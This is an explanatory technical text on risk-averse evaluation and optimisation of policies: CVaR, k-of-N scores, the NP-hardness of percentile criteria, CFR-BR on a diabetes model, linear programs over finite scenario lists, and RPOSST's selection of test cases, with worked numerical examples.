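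Chen and Bowling's proof has a looser bound, which shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). They used Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, because they needed only to show that N does not have to grow extremely fast as the required accuracy increases. To guarantee an error below 1% of the range at η = 0.2, the square-root bound requires about 10,000 draws, while the cube-root bound, converted to the same terms, requires 125 million.

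Even the tighter bound overstates the error in the running example. A's results have a range of 85, so the bound allows an error of 11.9 points at N = 50 and 3.8 at N = 500, while the true errors are 2.7 and 0.8. Most of the misplaced weight lies close to the cutoff, so the error depends mainly on how sharply the results rise there. A's results jump by 23 points at the cutoff, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, by a factor of 3.2 when N goes from 50 to 500. The evenly spread policy has no jump, and its error, (1 − η) / (2(N + 1)), shrinks almost tenfold over the same increase.

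The bound also requires results with a known range, so it gives no guarantee for losses that have no ceiling, such as the cost of an accident. Acerbi and Tasche's proof still applies to these losses if their average is finite, but it does not establish how many draws are enough.

### Why k-of-N never scores a policy below CVaR

For any policy, the k-of-N score is higher than the CVaR it approaches, as in the tables. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which gives CVaR as the highest value over all cutoffs z, provides a short proof. Applied to a sample of N results with η = k/N, it gives the average of the k worst results.

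The best cutoff for a sample can differ from the best cutoff for the whole distribution. For A at η = 0.2, 72 is a best cutoff for the whole distribution. If z is fixed at 72 in every sample of five, the formula's values average exactly 41, A's CVaR, because the samples' shortfalls below 72 average out to the whole distribution's. Choosing the best z for each sample separately can only raise the value. A sample of five 95s gives 72 with the fixed cutoff and 95 with the best one. A sample with two 10s and three 95s gives −52 with the fixed cutoff and 10 with the best one. Averaged over all samples, the best cutoffs give 54.1.

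This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, proved the general version for decisions optimised on a random sample. On average, the sample makes the best achievable result look better than it is, because the decision is optimised for the particular outcomes in the sample. They also proved that this optimistic bias never increases as the sample grows. It follows that the scores for 1-of-5, 2-of-10, 3-of-15 and so on never rise as they approach CVaR. For A, the first two scores are 54.1 and 49.2. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that the sample estimate of CVaR is biased but consistent, meaning that it is off on average for a given N but converges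 to the right value as N grows.

The guarantee is about the expected value, so a single run can easily come out lower, as when 1-of-5 gives A a 10. It also requires the two measures to have exactly the same fraction, which is a problem when the fraction doesn't give a whole number of results. The worst fifth of nine draws, for example, is 1.8 results. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) describes two common estimators of CVaR, both coherent. One rounds down and uses only the worst result. The other counts the worst result in full and gives the next-worst 0.8 as much weight. Rounding down gives 1-of-9, whose fraction is 0.11 instead of 0.2, and A's score drops to 37.1, below its CVaR of 41. Partial counting keeps the fraction at 0.2, so the guarantee still holds.

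The bias can make a policy appear to meet a developer's minimum standard when it doesn't. Suppose a policy must average at least 45 in its worst fifth of cases. A fails, with a CVaR of 41, but it passes on a 1-of-5 score of 54.1 and still passes on 2-of-10. It fails under 10-of-50, with 43.7. When the results are losses or errors, the sign flips, and k-of-N can only understate the average in the worst cases. This applies to the short tests of Morrill and colleagues, which the criteria score by their errors. When N is small, a small k-of-N error in those tests can hide a noticeably larger average error in the worst fraction k/N.

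## Why can k-of-N scores be optimised efficiently when a single percentile cannot?

With three policies and ten test cases, a developer can compute any of these scores in moments and deploy the winner. Scoring several thousand policies would be no harder in principle, since each one needs only its own sorted results. The choice of score starts to affect computing time when the developer wants the best of all possible policies, which is what training tries to find. The diabetes model that Chen and Bowling used has only nine states, three insulin doses and three meals a day, but a rule that fixes a dose for every state at every meal involves 27 choices, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, such rules. An efficient method has to find a good one without examining most of them.

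### Why one percentile is hard to raise

Suppose the developer sends a random share of traffic to policy A and the rest to policy B. This blend's result in each test case is the weighted average of A's and B's. With η = 0.2 for VaR and CVaR, the blends score as follows.

| Share of traffic to A | VaR | CVaR | 1-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (B alone) | 70 | 55 | 60.2 |
| One third | 50.7 | 50.3 | 61.1 |
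| Two thirds | 61.3 | 45.7 | 57.6 |
| All (A alone) | 72 | 41 | 54.1 |

A program that started from B and looked for small improvements in VaR would stay at B, because VaR falls as soon as any traffic moves to A. It would miss the score of 72 that A alone achieves. Neither CVaR nor 1-of-5 has such a dip, and 1-of-5 rises to a single peak near one third and then falls.

The valley exists because VaR excludes the lowest of the ten results, which comes from case 9 for B and case 10 for A. A blend of A and B does fairly badly in both cases, and VaR excludes only one of them.

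The number of possible peaks grows quickly with the number of versions of the world. Suppose there are 100 equally likely versions and the aim is to raise the tenth-lowest result. The best policy may do terribly in nine of them, and there are about 1.9 trillion ways to choose which nine. Finding a good policy for the other 91 is a different problem for each choice.

A score is *concave* if a blend never scores below the weighted average of its parts' scores. Any peak of a concave score is its highest point overall, so a program that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck on a lower peak. CVaR and k-of-N are concave, but the table shows that VaR is not.

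Erick Delage's 2009 doctoral thesis, which Chen and Bowling cite, proved that optimising a percentile is *NP-hard* under general uncertainty about rewards or about transitions (the probabilities of moving from one state to another), even if the policy acts for only a few steps. The proof is needed because valleys alone do not show that a problem is hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort, so most researchers assume that no such method exists.

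*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) showed that percentiles are easier to optimise under some special kinds of uncertainty. For example, if the uncertain rewards follow a normal distribution, so does a policy's expected total reward. Any low percentile of that total is its mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, which is concave. The hardness result therefore applies to methods that must handle whatever uncertainty distribution the data suggest.

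### Weights that never rise

Chen and Bowling looked for criteria that can be optimised efficiently under any uncertainty distribution that can be sampled. They proved that a percentile measure qualifies if its weight never increases from worse percentiles to better ones and, within each of a finite number of pieces, does not change too abruptly. CVaR's step and the gradually falling weights of k-of-N meet both conditions. VaR's spike fails the first, because the weight rises from zero at the worse percentiles to a positive value at the spike.

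The condition guarantees a concave score because any weight that never rises can be built by adding steps of different widths. Each step corresponds to CVaR at some level, so the whole score is a weighted average of CVaRs, and a weighted average of concave scores is concave. If the weight rises anywhere, at least one step must be subtracted, and subtracting a concave score can make the total non-concave.

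Chen and Bowling conjectured that some form of the condition is also necessary for efficient optimisation, but did not prove it. Their evidence was that the condition separated the criteria then known to be easy to optimise from those known to be hard. Any such theorem would have to concern uncertainty in general, since a percentile can be easy to optimise when the uncertainty has a convenient form, as in the normal-distribution exception.

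### The k-of-N game

To find the best policy for a k-of-N measure, Chen and Bowling turn the sampling procedure into a game between a decision maker and an adversary. A *model* here means one complete version of the world, with its own rewards and transitions.

1. Chance draws N models from the uncertainty distribution.
2. The adversary chooses k of them.
3. Chance picks one of those k at random.
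4. The decision maker acts in that model for a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. It sees the states it reaches but never learns which model it is in.

The decision maker receives the total reward and the adversary loses the same amount. The adversary does best against any given policy by choosing the k models in which that policy earns least. The policy's expected reward is then, by definition, its k-of-N score.

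In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If another policy had a higher k-of-N score than the equilibrium policy, it would earn at least that score against every adversary, including the equilibrium one, so the decision maker would gain by switching to it. An equilibrium rules this out, so no such policy exists.

In the running example, suppose the decision maker can choose any blend of A, B and C under 1-of-5. The equilibrium is about 33% A and 67% B. This blend gets 50.4 in both case 9 and case 10, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one to the other. The blend's 1-of-5 score is 61.2, a point higher than B's alone.

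In the k-of-N game, an adversary picks the cases that count, and the developer looks for a policy that holds up whichever cases the adversary picks. VaR differs because the developer in effect picks both the policy and the cases to ignore, and each choice depends on the other.

### Learning against a best response

The decision maker's strategy has a manageable size, but a full strategy for the adversary would specify a reply to every possible draw of N models, and there can be infinitely many draws. Chen and Bowling borrowed a solution from computer poker.

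*Regret* is how much worse a sequence of choices did than the best fixed alternative. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues) introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which tracks regret separately at every decision point and shifts the strategy towards actions that would have done better. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

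Ordinary CFR has to store a strategy for each player. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) replaces one of the learners with an opponent that always plays its best response to the other player's current strategy. This opponent has no positive regret because it makes the best possible reply in every round, so only the other player has to learn. The method, CFR-BR, was designed for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 10¹⁸ states.

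In the k-of-N game, finding the best response takes only a sort. One iteration goes like this:

1. Draw N models from the uncertainty distribution.
2. Compute the current policy's expected total reward in each.
3. Sort the models and keep the k with the lowest rewards.
4. Pick one of those k at random.
5. At each decision point, work out how much better or worse each action would have done in that model than the current policy, and add the difference to the action's running total.
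6. Form a new policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

Suppose the only decision is whether to run A, B or C, the measure is 1-of-5, and the decision maker starts with equal shares. The first draw gives cases 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. The equal blend does worst in case 10, scoring 42.7. A would have scored 32.7 points less than the blend in that case, B 27.3 more and C 5.3 more. The next policy is therefore 84% B and 16% C.

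If case 9 is the lowest in the next iteration, A would have beaten the new blend by 30 points, which raises A's total to −2.6. Another such draw would bring A back into the blend. The iterations keep correcting the policy in this way, moving it towards the blend of A and B that protects against both cases.

Johanson and colleagues proved that the error after T iterations shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so guaranteeing half the error takes about four times as many iterations. They also proved that if the algorithm stops at a randomly chosen iteration, the current policy is probably close to equilibrium, so they don't need to store an average of all the earlier policies. In practice they stop when it is convenient, and expect that to be random enough.

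The bound depends on the number of decision points but not on the size of the adversary's strategy. For the diabetes model with uncertain transitions, Chen and Bowling's version of the bound requires about 10¹⁷ iterations to guarantee, with 90% probability, an error within 1% of the range of total rewards, which is too many to run in practice. The bound is useful for showing how computation grows with the size of the problem, but it is little help in predicting how long a particular run will take.

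### The cost of remembering

When transitions are uncertain, the best policy has to remember past events because they are evidence about which model applies. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) gives an example with two possible environments. The controller can repeat a harmless action, count how often each outcome follows, and guess the environment from the frequencies. It then commits to an action that succeeds in one environment and fails in the other. The chance of a wrong guess shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, but a controller that forgot the outcomes could only guess blindly.

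A policy that depends on the past has many more decision points. If only the rewards are uncertain and the patient doesn't observe them while acting, the past gives no useful information, so the diabetes policy needs only 27 decisions, one for each of nine states at each of three meals. If the transitions are uncertain, it needs one for every possible history, or 6,813. Extending the plan to two days, or six meals, would raise these numbers to 54 and 134 million. Chen and Bowling's time bound grows with the cube of the number of decision points, so it is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions but exponential in the horizon.

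They argue that many real problems have short horizons, and cite clinical trials of treatment sequences for schizophrenia and depression that have only two or three stages. For longer problems, the difference between an easy criterion and a hard one largely disappears. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, shows that even finding the one policy with the best average over several models is NP-hard. Denton (2023) shows that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard.

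Forbidding memory does not make optimisation easier. For policies that depend only on the current state and run indefinitely, considered by Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, it is NP-hard to optimise either the average over models or a mixture of the average and CVaR. Concavity fails here because a blend of two policies has to store which one was picked at the start, so a blend of memoryless policies usually isn't memoryless. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes with an Application*, also attribute the main difficulty to the enormous number of combinations of actions, whatever the risk measure.

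The advantage of k-of-N is therefore narrow. When the horizon is fixed and short, and policies may use memory and randomness, k-of-N scores can be optimised in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, while optimising a single percentile remains NP-hard.

### The diabetes experiment

Chen and Bowling tested CFR-BR on this diabetes model. Each of its nine states combined a blood glucose level with a meal size. The rewards came from normal distributions, and the transitions varied between patients, some of whom responded to insulin much less predictably than others. Because a single sensitivity factor affected all of a patient's transitions, the uncertainty was correlated across states, which many earlier methods could not handle.

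Besides the 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies, they computed a 1-of-1 policy and an optimal policy for the *mean model*, whose rewards and transitions are averaged over the uncertainty distribution.

The mean-model policy did poorly on the sampled models, and 1-of-1 beat it at almost every percentile. The 1-of-1 score is the average result over many models, which differs from the result in an average model. Suppose half of all patients always stay at a healthy glucose level from one meal to the next and the other half never do. The chance that a random patient stays healthy through two steps is 50%. In the mean model, which matches none of these patients, each step has a 50% chance, so the chance for two steps is only 25%.

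The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth of models and worse elsewhere, because 10-of-50 puts less weight on models outside the worst fifth. In the game, this weight is the share of iterations in which the policy learns from such a model, which is about a third under 1-of-5 and 11% under 10-of-50.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can handle general uncertainty and that the choice of measure changes the policy in the expected direction. But it uses only one synthetic task, which is too small to test how well the method works on larger problems. Chen and Bowling left large and continuous problems to future work.

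### Training for CVaR in 2025 and 2026

Most current work on CVaR in reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy's parameters after each batch of episodes, usually with the CVaR *policy gradient*. This method finds the cutoff for the worst fraction η of total rewards in the batch, then makes the actions taken in the episodes below it less likely, in proportion to how far each total fell below the cutoff.

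*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes how much data this wastes. At η = 0.05, the update uses only 50 episodes from a batch of 1,000. The policy therefore learns nothing from episodes that went well, a problem known as *blindness to success*. CFR-BR is similarly wasteful, since each iteration of 10-of-50 evaluates 50 models but learns from only one.

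Learning can even stop. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of episodes and scores 0 each time. At η = 0.05 the cutoff is 0, so no episode falls below it and the update is zero. The robot gets no signal to fail less often, even though its worst 5% of episodes are all failures.

Researchers have tried several remedies since 2022. One samples more high-risk situations, which requires some control over the environment. Another mixes the cautious policy with one trained for the average, and works best when the two agree in most states. A method from 2025 caps every episode's total at the cutoff and trains for the average of the capped totals. Successful episodes then count, but scoring above the cutoff earns nothing extra. The method follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because once the cutoff is fixed, raising CVaR means reducing the average shortfall below it. But the right cutoff is the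 best policy's cutoff, which nobody knows in advance.

Luo and Delage's own method relies on CVaR being the average of all the percentiles in the tail. It estimates those percentiles with *dynamic programming*, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This lets the method learn from every episode. In their experiments, it learned substantially faster than the plain CVaR gradient and consistently beat the other methods they tested.

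Percentiles make the optimisation easier here because Luo and Delage deal with chance events within a single environment, where the program can update its estimates as events unfold. Delage's hardness result concerns a hidden model that stays the same throughout an episode, and that problem is still hard. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers usually settle for a lower bound on the percentile, which they get by planning for the worst model in a set that probably contains the true one. These sets are often far too large. In one small example the bound was 0.025, when the true percentile was more than six times as high. Their alternative still gives only a lower bound, but a tighter one, and it avoids building such sets.

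A developer who trains with a CVaR policy gradient in one simulator is protected against bad luck in that simulator, but not against the simulator being wrong. Drawing a new model for each episode exposes training to both risks, but a bad episode may then reflect either a hard model or an unlucky run in an easy one. The k-of-N game separates the two by averaging out the luck within each model before ranking the models.

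The newer methods also lose the guarantee that made the k-of-N game attractive. CVaR is concave over mixtures of whole policies, but generally not in the weights of a neural network, so a gradient method can stop at a local peak. Global guarantees are hard to obtain even with small tables instead of networks. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) learn a policy from one continuous run of a system, without knowing its transition probabilities. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one late enough in training.

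## How does a finite list of possibilities make the computation exact?

With k/N fixed, the k-of-N score equals CVaR only in the limit of infinitely many sampled cases, which no program can draw. Morrill and colleagues avoid this problem for uncertainty distributions with *finite support*, which put all their probability on a finite list of possibilities, such as the ten test cases in the running example. An infinite sample would contain each case in exact proportion to its probability, so a program can use the probabilities directly instead of sampling.

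### Filling the tail from the worst end

The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out the policy's result for every possibility on the list.
2. Sort the possibilities from worst to best for that policy.
3. Go down the sorted list and take each possibility's whole probability until the total reaches η. From the last one, take only as much as still fits.
4. Average the results, using the amounts taken as weights.

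If p(i) is the probability of the i-th worst possibility, the amount taken from it is

α(i) = min( p(i), η − total already taken )

and its weight in the average is α(i)/η. At η = 0.15, each policy's worst case supplies 0.1 and its second-worst supplies the remaining 0.05, so the weights are two thirds and one third.

| Policy | Worst result (weight 2/3) | Second-worst (weight 1/3) | CVaR, η = 0.15 |
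|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 72 | 30.7 |
| B | 40 | 70 | **50** |
| C | 48 | 52 | 49.3 |

B and C are almost tied here. B leads by 5 points at η = 0.2, and C leads by 8 at η = 0.1.

Once the policy has been run under each possibility, the main remaining computation is sorting the results. Sorting 1,000 results takes about 10,000 comparisons, which is trivial compared with running the policy 1,000 times.

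The gain is larger when a program searches for the best option, as in the k-of-N game. With sampling, the program can only estimate how good its choice was in each round, so the guarantee applies to a round picked at random. Guaranteeing with 90% probability that this round is a good one requires an error bound ten times as large. If several options remain at the end, comparing them takes more sampling, and the program may still pick the wrong one. With a finite list, Morrill and colleagues compute every round's score exactly, keep the best round and compare the options directly, so their guarantee holds with certainty instead of with high probability.

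To compute the measure exactly, the program must evaluate every model on the list in each round. A list of 2,000 models takes 2,000 evaluations, compared with 50 for the 10-of-50 measure. The method also takes the result matrix as given, so it does not correct for chance variation in the entries.

### Finding the best blend

A finite list also makes it easy to find the best way to divide traffic between policies. The problem becomes a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

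The variables are each policy's share of the traffic, a cutoff z, and a shortfall d(i) for each case. If r(i) is the blend's average result in case i, the program is

maximise z − [ p(1)d(1) + … + p(10)d(10) ] / η

subject to d(i) ≥ z − r(i) and d(i) ≥ 0 for every case, with shares that are never negative and add up to one. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the shortfalls written out as variables. The running example needs 14 variables: three shares, one cutoff and ten shortfalls. Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza (2007), in *Conditional value at risk and related linear programming models for portfolio optimization*, use the same program to divide an investor's money between securities.

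At η = 0.1, where only the worst case counts, the best blend is about 12% B and 88% C.

| | Case 9 | Case 10 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| 12% B, 88% C | 50.6 | 50.6 | **50.6** |

The blend scores at least 75 in the other eight cases. Its lowest score is 2.6 points above C's lowest, because B does well in case 10, where C scores lowest.

To see that no blend can do better, suppose an adversary puts 65% of the weight on case 9 and 35% on case 10. B and C then both average 50.6 and A averages 50.1, so every blend of the three averages at most 50.6. Finding the adversary's best weights is also a linear program. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) attributes this to the cap on each case's probability, which restricts the allowed weights to a region with flat sides.

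The same blend is still the best at η = 0.15, where its 50.6 beats B's 50. From about η = 0.155 upwards, no blend beats the best single policy.

### Is it acceptable to average over a lottery?

The blend's score of 50.6 is an average over lottery draws, and no single run gets it. In case 10, a run scores 48 if the lottery picks C and 70 if it picks B. In case 9, it scores 52 with C and 40 with B. Whether the average is a useful guide depends on how many times the developer draws.

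A service that draws a policy separately for each of a million requests will average very close to 50.6, even if every request arrives under the conditions of case 10. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) discusses a planner who assigns treatments to a population, for whom a fractional choice means diversifying treatments instead of gambling on one. If the results are revenue or total hours saved, the developer should be content with the average. Relying on the average is harder to defend if each result belongs to a different person, since 12% of the people in case 9 get a result of 40 and would have done better under C.

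A developer who ships one policy to everyone draws from the blend only once, so the tail should cover bad luck in the draw as well as bad conditions. The worst tenth of the blend's outcomes then consists of B's 40 in case 9 and C's 48 in case 10, weighted by how often each occurs. Their average is 47.1, below the 48 that C gets alone.

No lottery can do better than its best member under this joint calculation. For any fixed cutoff z, the lottery's value in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is the weighted average of its members' values, and each member's value is at least as good at its own best cutoff. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, show that randomising brings no benefit under most risk measures when the probabilities are known.

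They also show that randomising can help when the probabilities are unknown. In one example, an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, loses a dollar if a ball drawn from the urn has that colour, and wins a dollar otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, the urn might contain only that colour, in which case the player is certain to lose. Choosing the colour by a coin flip makes the expected payoff zero whatever the urn contains. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction between known and unknown distributions.

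Like the coin flip in the urn game, the blend of B and C protects only the average, in this case against any reweighting of cases 9 and 10. The player in the urn game still wins or loses a whole dollar. The protection also depends on committing to the lottery in advance, because a developer who draws B and then looks at the table again will see a worst case of 40 and want to switch to C.

*The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (Sadana and Delage, 2020) gives an example in which averaging over the lottery leads to a plainly bad choice. An agency wants to limit smuggling across a river and can block two of three routes. Two are tunnels that carry 10 units each, and the third is a bridge that carries 9 (the numbers are illustrative but satisfy the paper's conditions). Repairs will cut one tunnel's flow by 4, but nobody knows which. There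 is a 50% chance of snow, which would cut the bridge's flow by 4.

If the agency blocks both tunnels, the flow over the bridge is 9 or 5, with equal probability. If it blocks the bridge and flips a coin to choose a tunnel, the flow through the other tunnel is 10 or 6, with equal probability. Blocking both tunnels is clearly better, but an agency that averaged over the coin flip before minimising CVaR would choose the coin flip. The averaging gives a flow of 8 wherever the repairs are, which is lower than the flow of 9 in the worst half of outcomes when both tunnels are blocked.

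Sadana and Delage therefore calculate CVaR over both the scenario and the random choice of plan, under the worst-case probabilities. In their experiments, a fixed plan was often best. When randomising helped, it improved the score by 4% on average, and by 19% on scenarios they had not used to choose the plan.

The joint calculation is right for a developer choosing one policy for a single release, and the linear program's 50.6 is misleading in that case. The linear program suits a developer who will actually split the traffic and cares about the total.

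### Where the list comes from

Some lists consist of named scenarios, such as the combinations of repairs and snow in the smuggling example. Others come from records, and Mansini and colleagues note that investors typically treat past periods as equally likely future scenarios. An ensemble of trained networks also gives a finite list, with one possibility per network. Mohammedalamen and colleagues sampled repeatedly from such an ensemble to make a policy cautious, but a program could instead sort all the networks and fill the tail exactly.

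The entries can also be different ways of weighting the test cases. Morrill and colleagues use four weightings. One treats all cases equally, and the other three put increasing weight on cases where the tuning policies (existing policies run to learn about the cases) did badly. The most extreme weighting gives a hard case up to about 55 times the weight of an easy one.

The choice of entries changes what counts as a bad outcome. Suppose the developer lists only two equally likely weightings, one with 10% on case 10 and one with 25%. For any η up to 0.5, a policy's score is then the lower of its two averages. B gets 73.7, A gets 71.8 and C gets 66.3. A's 10 now lowers its score much less than when each case was its own entry, because both averages also include A's high scores on other cases.

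Samples from a probability distribution can also form a list. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this approach for a system that learns a task from demonstrations. The demonstrations don't settle what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, so many reward functions (rules that score each action in each state) could explain them. Brown and colleagues draw 2,000 reward functions in proportion to their plausibility, give each a probability of 1/2,000, and look for the policy that maximises

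λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of return

where λ runs from 0, for full caution, to 1, for none. They call the method BROIL.

BROIL is also a linear program, even though it builds a policy from scratch instead of blending finished ones. Its variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Under any one reward function, the policy's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. This works because only the rewards are uncertain. If the transitions were uncertain, the frequencies would differ from one possibility to the next, which is why the problems in the previous section are so much harder. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

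In one of their experiments, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement is expensive. Doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as a machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and η = 0.01, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in the two middle stages of ageing. Settings in between slightly reduced the average return but greatly improved returns in the tail. The policy's randomness is easy to accept here because the factory has many machines.

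A second experiment used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration didn't cover one corner, where the shortest way out led through red. At η = 0.05 and λ = 0, the policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because some of the sampled reward functions also penalized white cells, which made a long detour the greater risk. When Brown and colleagues instead scored each policy by how much it outperformed the demonstrator, the most cautious policy avoided red altogether. Both versions used the same 2,000 sampled reward functions, but the new scoring changed which ones counted as the worst.

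BROIL requires known transitions and a list of discrete states and actions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous problems with unknown transitions by replacing the linear program with gradual adjustments to the policy. Brown and colleagues warn that the samples are hard to obtain for complex tasks and that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

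### The price of a short list

If a policy's worst possibility has a probability of at least η, it fills the whole tail and CVaR equals the worst case, as in the running example at any η up to 0.1. With equal weights, CVaR at η = 0.01 differs from the worst case only if the list has more than 100 entries, and some of Morrill and colleagues' experiments at that level had fewer. CVaR can also equal the worst case on a long list if the weights are uneven. A worst possibility with a probability of 30% fills the tail at η = 0.2, however many others there are.

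Rockafellar and Uryasev pointed out this collapse in their 2002 paper and expected it in planning problems whose first stage has only a few scenarios. The objections to worst-case scoring then apply again, even if the developer meant η = 0.05 as a moderate compromise.

The calculation is exact for any given list, but when the list is short, omitting or duplicating one case can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose the developer had left out case 10 and weighted the other nine cases equally. At η = 0.2, A's score would rise from 41 to 82.2, ahead of C at 62.2 and B at 56. Now suppose case 10 is on the list but case 9 appears twice, perhaps because two testers described the same condition in different words. With all eleven entries weighted equally, B drops from 55 to 42.7 and from first place to last, behind C at 50.2 and A at 43.8.

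Drawing a long list at random makes it less dependent on one person's choices, but brings back sampling error and the optimistic bias of k-of-N scores. With 2,000 samples and η = 0.01, the tail consists of 20 samples. A possibility with a true probability of one in 10,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing, and then it doesn't affect the score, however disastrous it would be.

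## How can a few test cases be chosen to stand in for a large pool?

Calculating an exact tail score requires a result for every possibility on the list, and a developer who keeps training has to collect those results again for each new batch of candidates. Sony AI faced this problem in February 2023, when it released GT Sophy to players for a limited time and had to pick one driver from hundreds of good ones. According to Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023), the team wanted a fixed test it could reuse through many rounds of development to track improvement.

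Morrill and colleagues designed RPOSST to choose a few test cases that can stand in for a large pool. It applies the tail criterion to the gap between a policy's score on the short test and its score on the full pool, so a policy that fails everywhere adds no error as long as the short test also gives it a failing score.

### Inputs and error

RPOSST needs five inputs:

- a result matrix for a set of existing *tuning policies*
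- one or more *target distributions*, each a weighting of the full pool that the short test should reproduce
- an uncertainty distribution over pairs, each made up of a tuning policy and a target distribution
- the test size m, which is the number of cases to keep
- the level of caution, given as k and N or as η

Let A(i, j) be policy j's result in case i, w(i) the target weight of that case, and ŵ(i) its weight in the short test, which is zero if the short test leaves it out. The error for a pair is

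error = | Σ ŵ(i) A(i, j) − Σ w(i) A(i, j) |

where both sums run over all the cases in the pool. Any convex measure of the gap would work, such as its square, but Morrill and colleagues use the absolute difference in their experiments.

Filling the matrix takes the most work. The 46 Gran Turismo policies form 1,035 pairings, which at twenty races each makes 20,700 races. A test with two opponents saves 880 races per new candidate, so it makes up for those races after 24 candidates, or sooner if the developer needed some of them anyway. RPOSST also requires a complete matrix. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes this requirement for language models by predicting scores from collections in which different models answered different questions.

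### Three cases and three policies

Suppose there are three cases in the pool and three tuning policies. There is one target distribution, which weights the cases equally, and only the largest error counts.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Full score** | **0.7** | **0.5** | **0.2** |

If only one test case can be chosen, c2 is best, with a largest error of 0.2, but the best pair does not include c2.

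| Short test | Error for P | Error for Q | Error for R | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c2 (weight 0.833) and c1 (0.167) | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| c1 and c3, equal weights | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| c1 (0.444) and c3 (0.556) | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.011 | **0.078** |

On its own, c1 scores P too high and Q too low, while c3 does the opposite, so their errors largely cancel. A program that added cases one at a time would start with c2 and could do no better than 0.117 with a second case.

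Adding cases one at a time can give a much worse result. The RPOSST poster by Morrill and colleagues gives an example with five policies of increasing strength, each of which also serves as an opponent. A policy gets +1 against a weaker opponent, −1 against a stronger one and 0 against itself. The best single opponent is the middle one, with a largest error of 0.6. Adding any second opponent to it, with any weights, leaves the largest error at 0.6 or more. Choosing the second and fourth opponents instead reduces it to 0.2. The best three opponents are the first, third and fifth, which include neither of that pair and reduce the largest error to 0.07.

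### Learning the weights

RPOSST finds the weights by playing the k-of-N game. The adversary now picks pairs of a tuning policy and a target distribution instead of models of the world. In the main version of the algorithm, one round goes like this:

1. For every possible set of m cases, turn the cases' running totals into weights in proportion to the totals. If all the totals are zero, use equal weights.
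2. For each set, draw N pairs from the uncertainty distribution.
3. Compute the short test's error on each pair and keep the k largest errors.
4. For each case in the set, work out how much extra weight on it would have reduced those k errors, compared with the current weights. Add the average to the case's running total, and reset the total to zero if it is negative.

The last step is an update rule called *regret matching+*, which resets an action's total regret to zero whenever it turns negative, so the action can recover at once. The rule in Chen and Bowling's game let the total go far below zero, so an action that did badly early on could take many rounds to recover.

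Suppose the set contains c1 and c3 from the example, and the adversary always picks the policy with the largest error. Q gets 0.2 in c1 and 0.6 in c3, so with equal starting weights its score is 0.4, which is 0.1 too low. c3 therefore gains 0.2 and c1 loses 0.2. The rule resets c1's loss to zero, so all the weight is on c3 in the next round.

| Round | Weight on c1 | Weight on c3 | Largest error | Policy |
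|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Q |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | P |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.186 | Q |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.557 | **0.079** | P |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.285 | 0.186 | Q |

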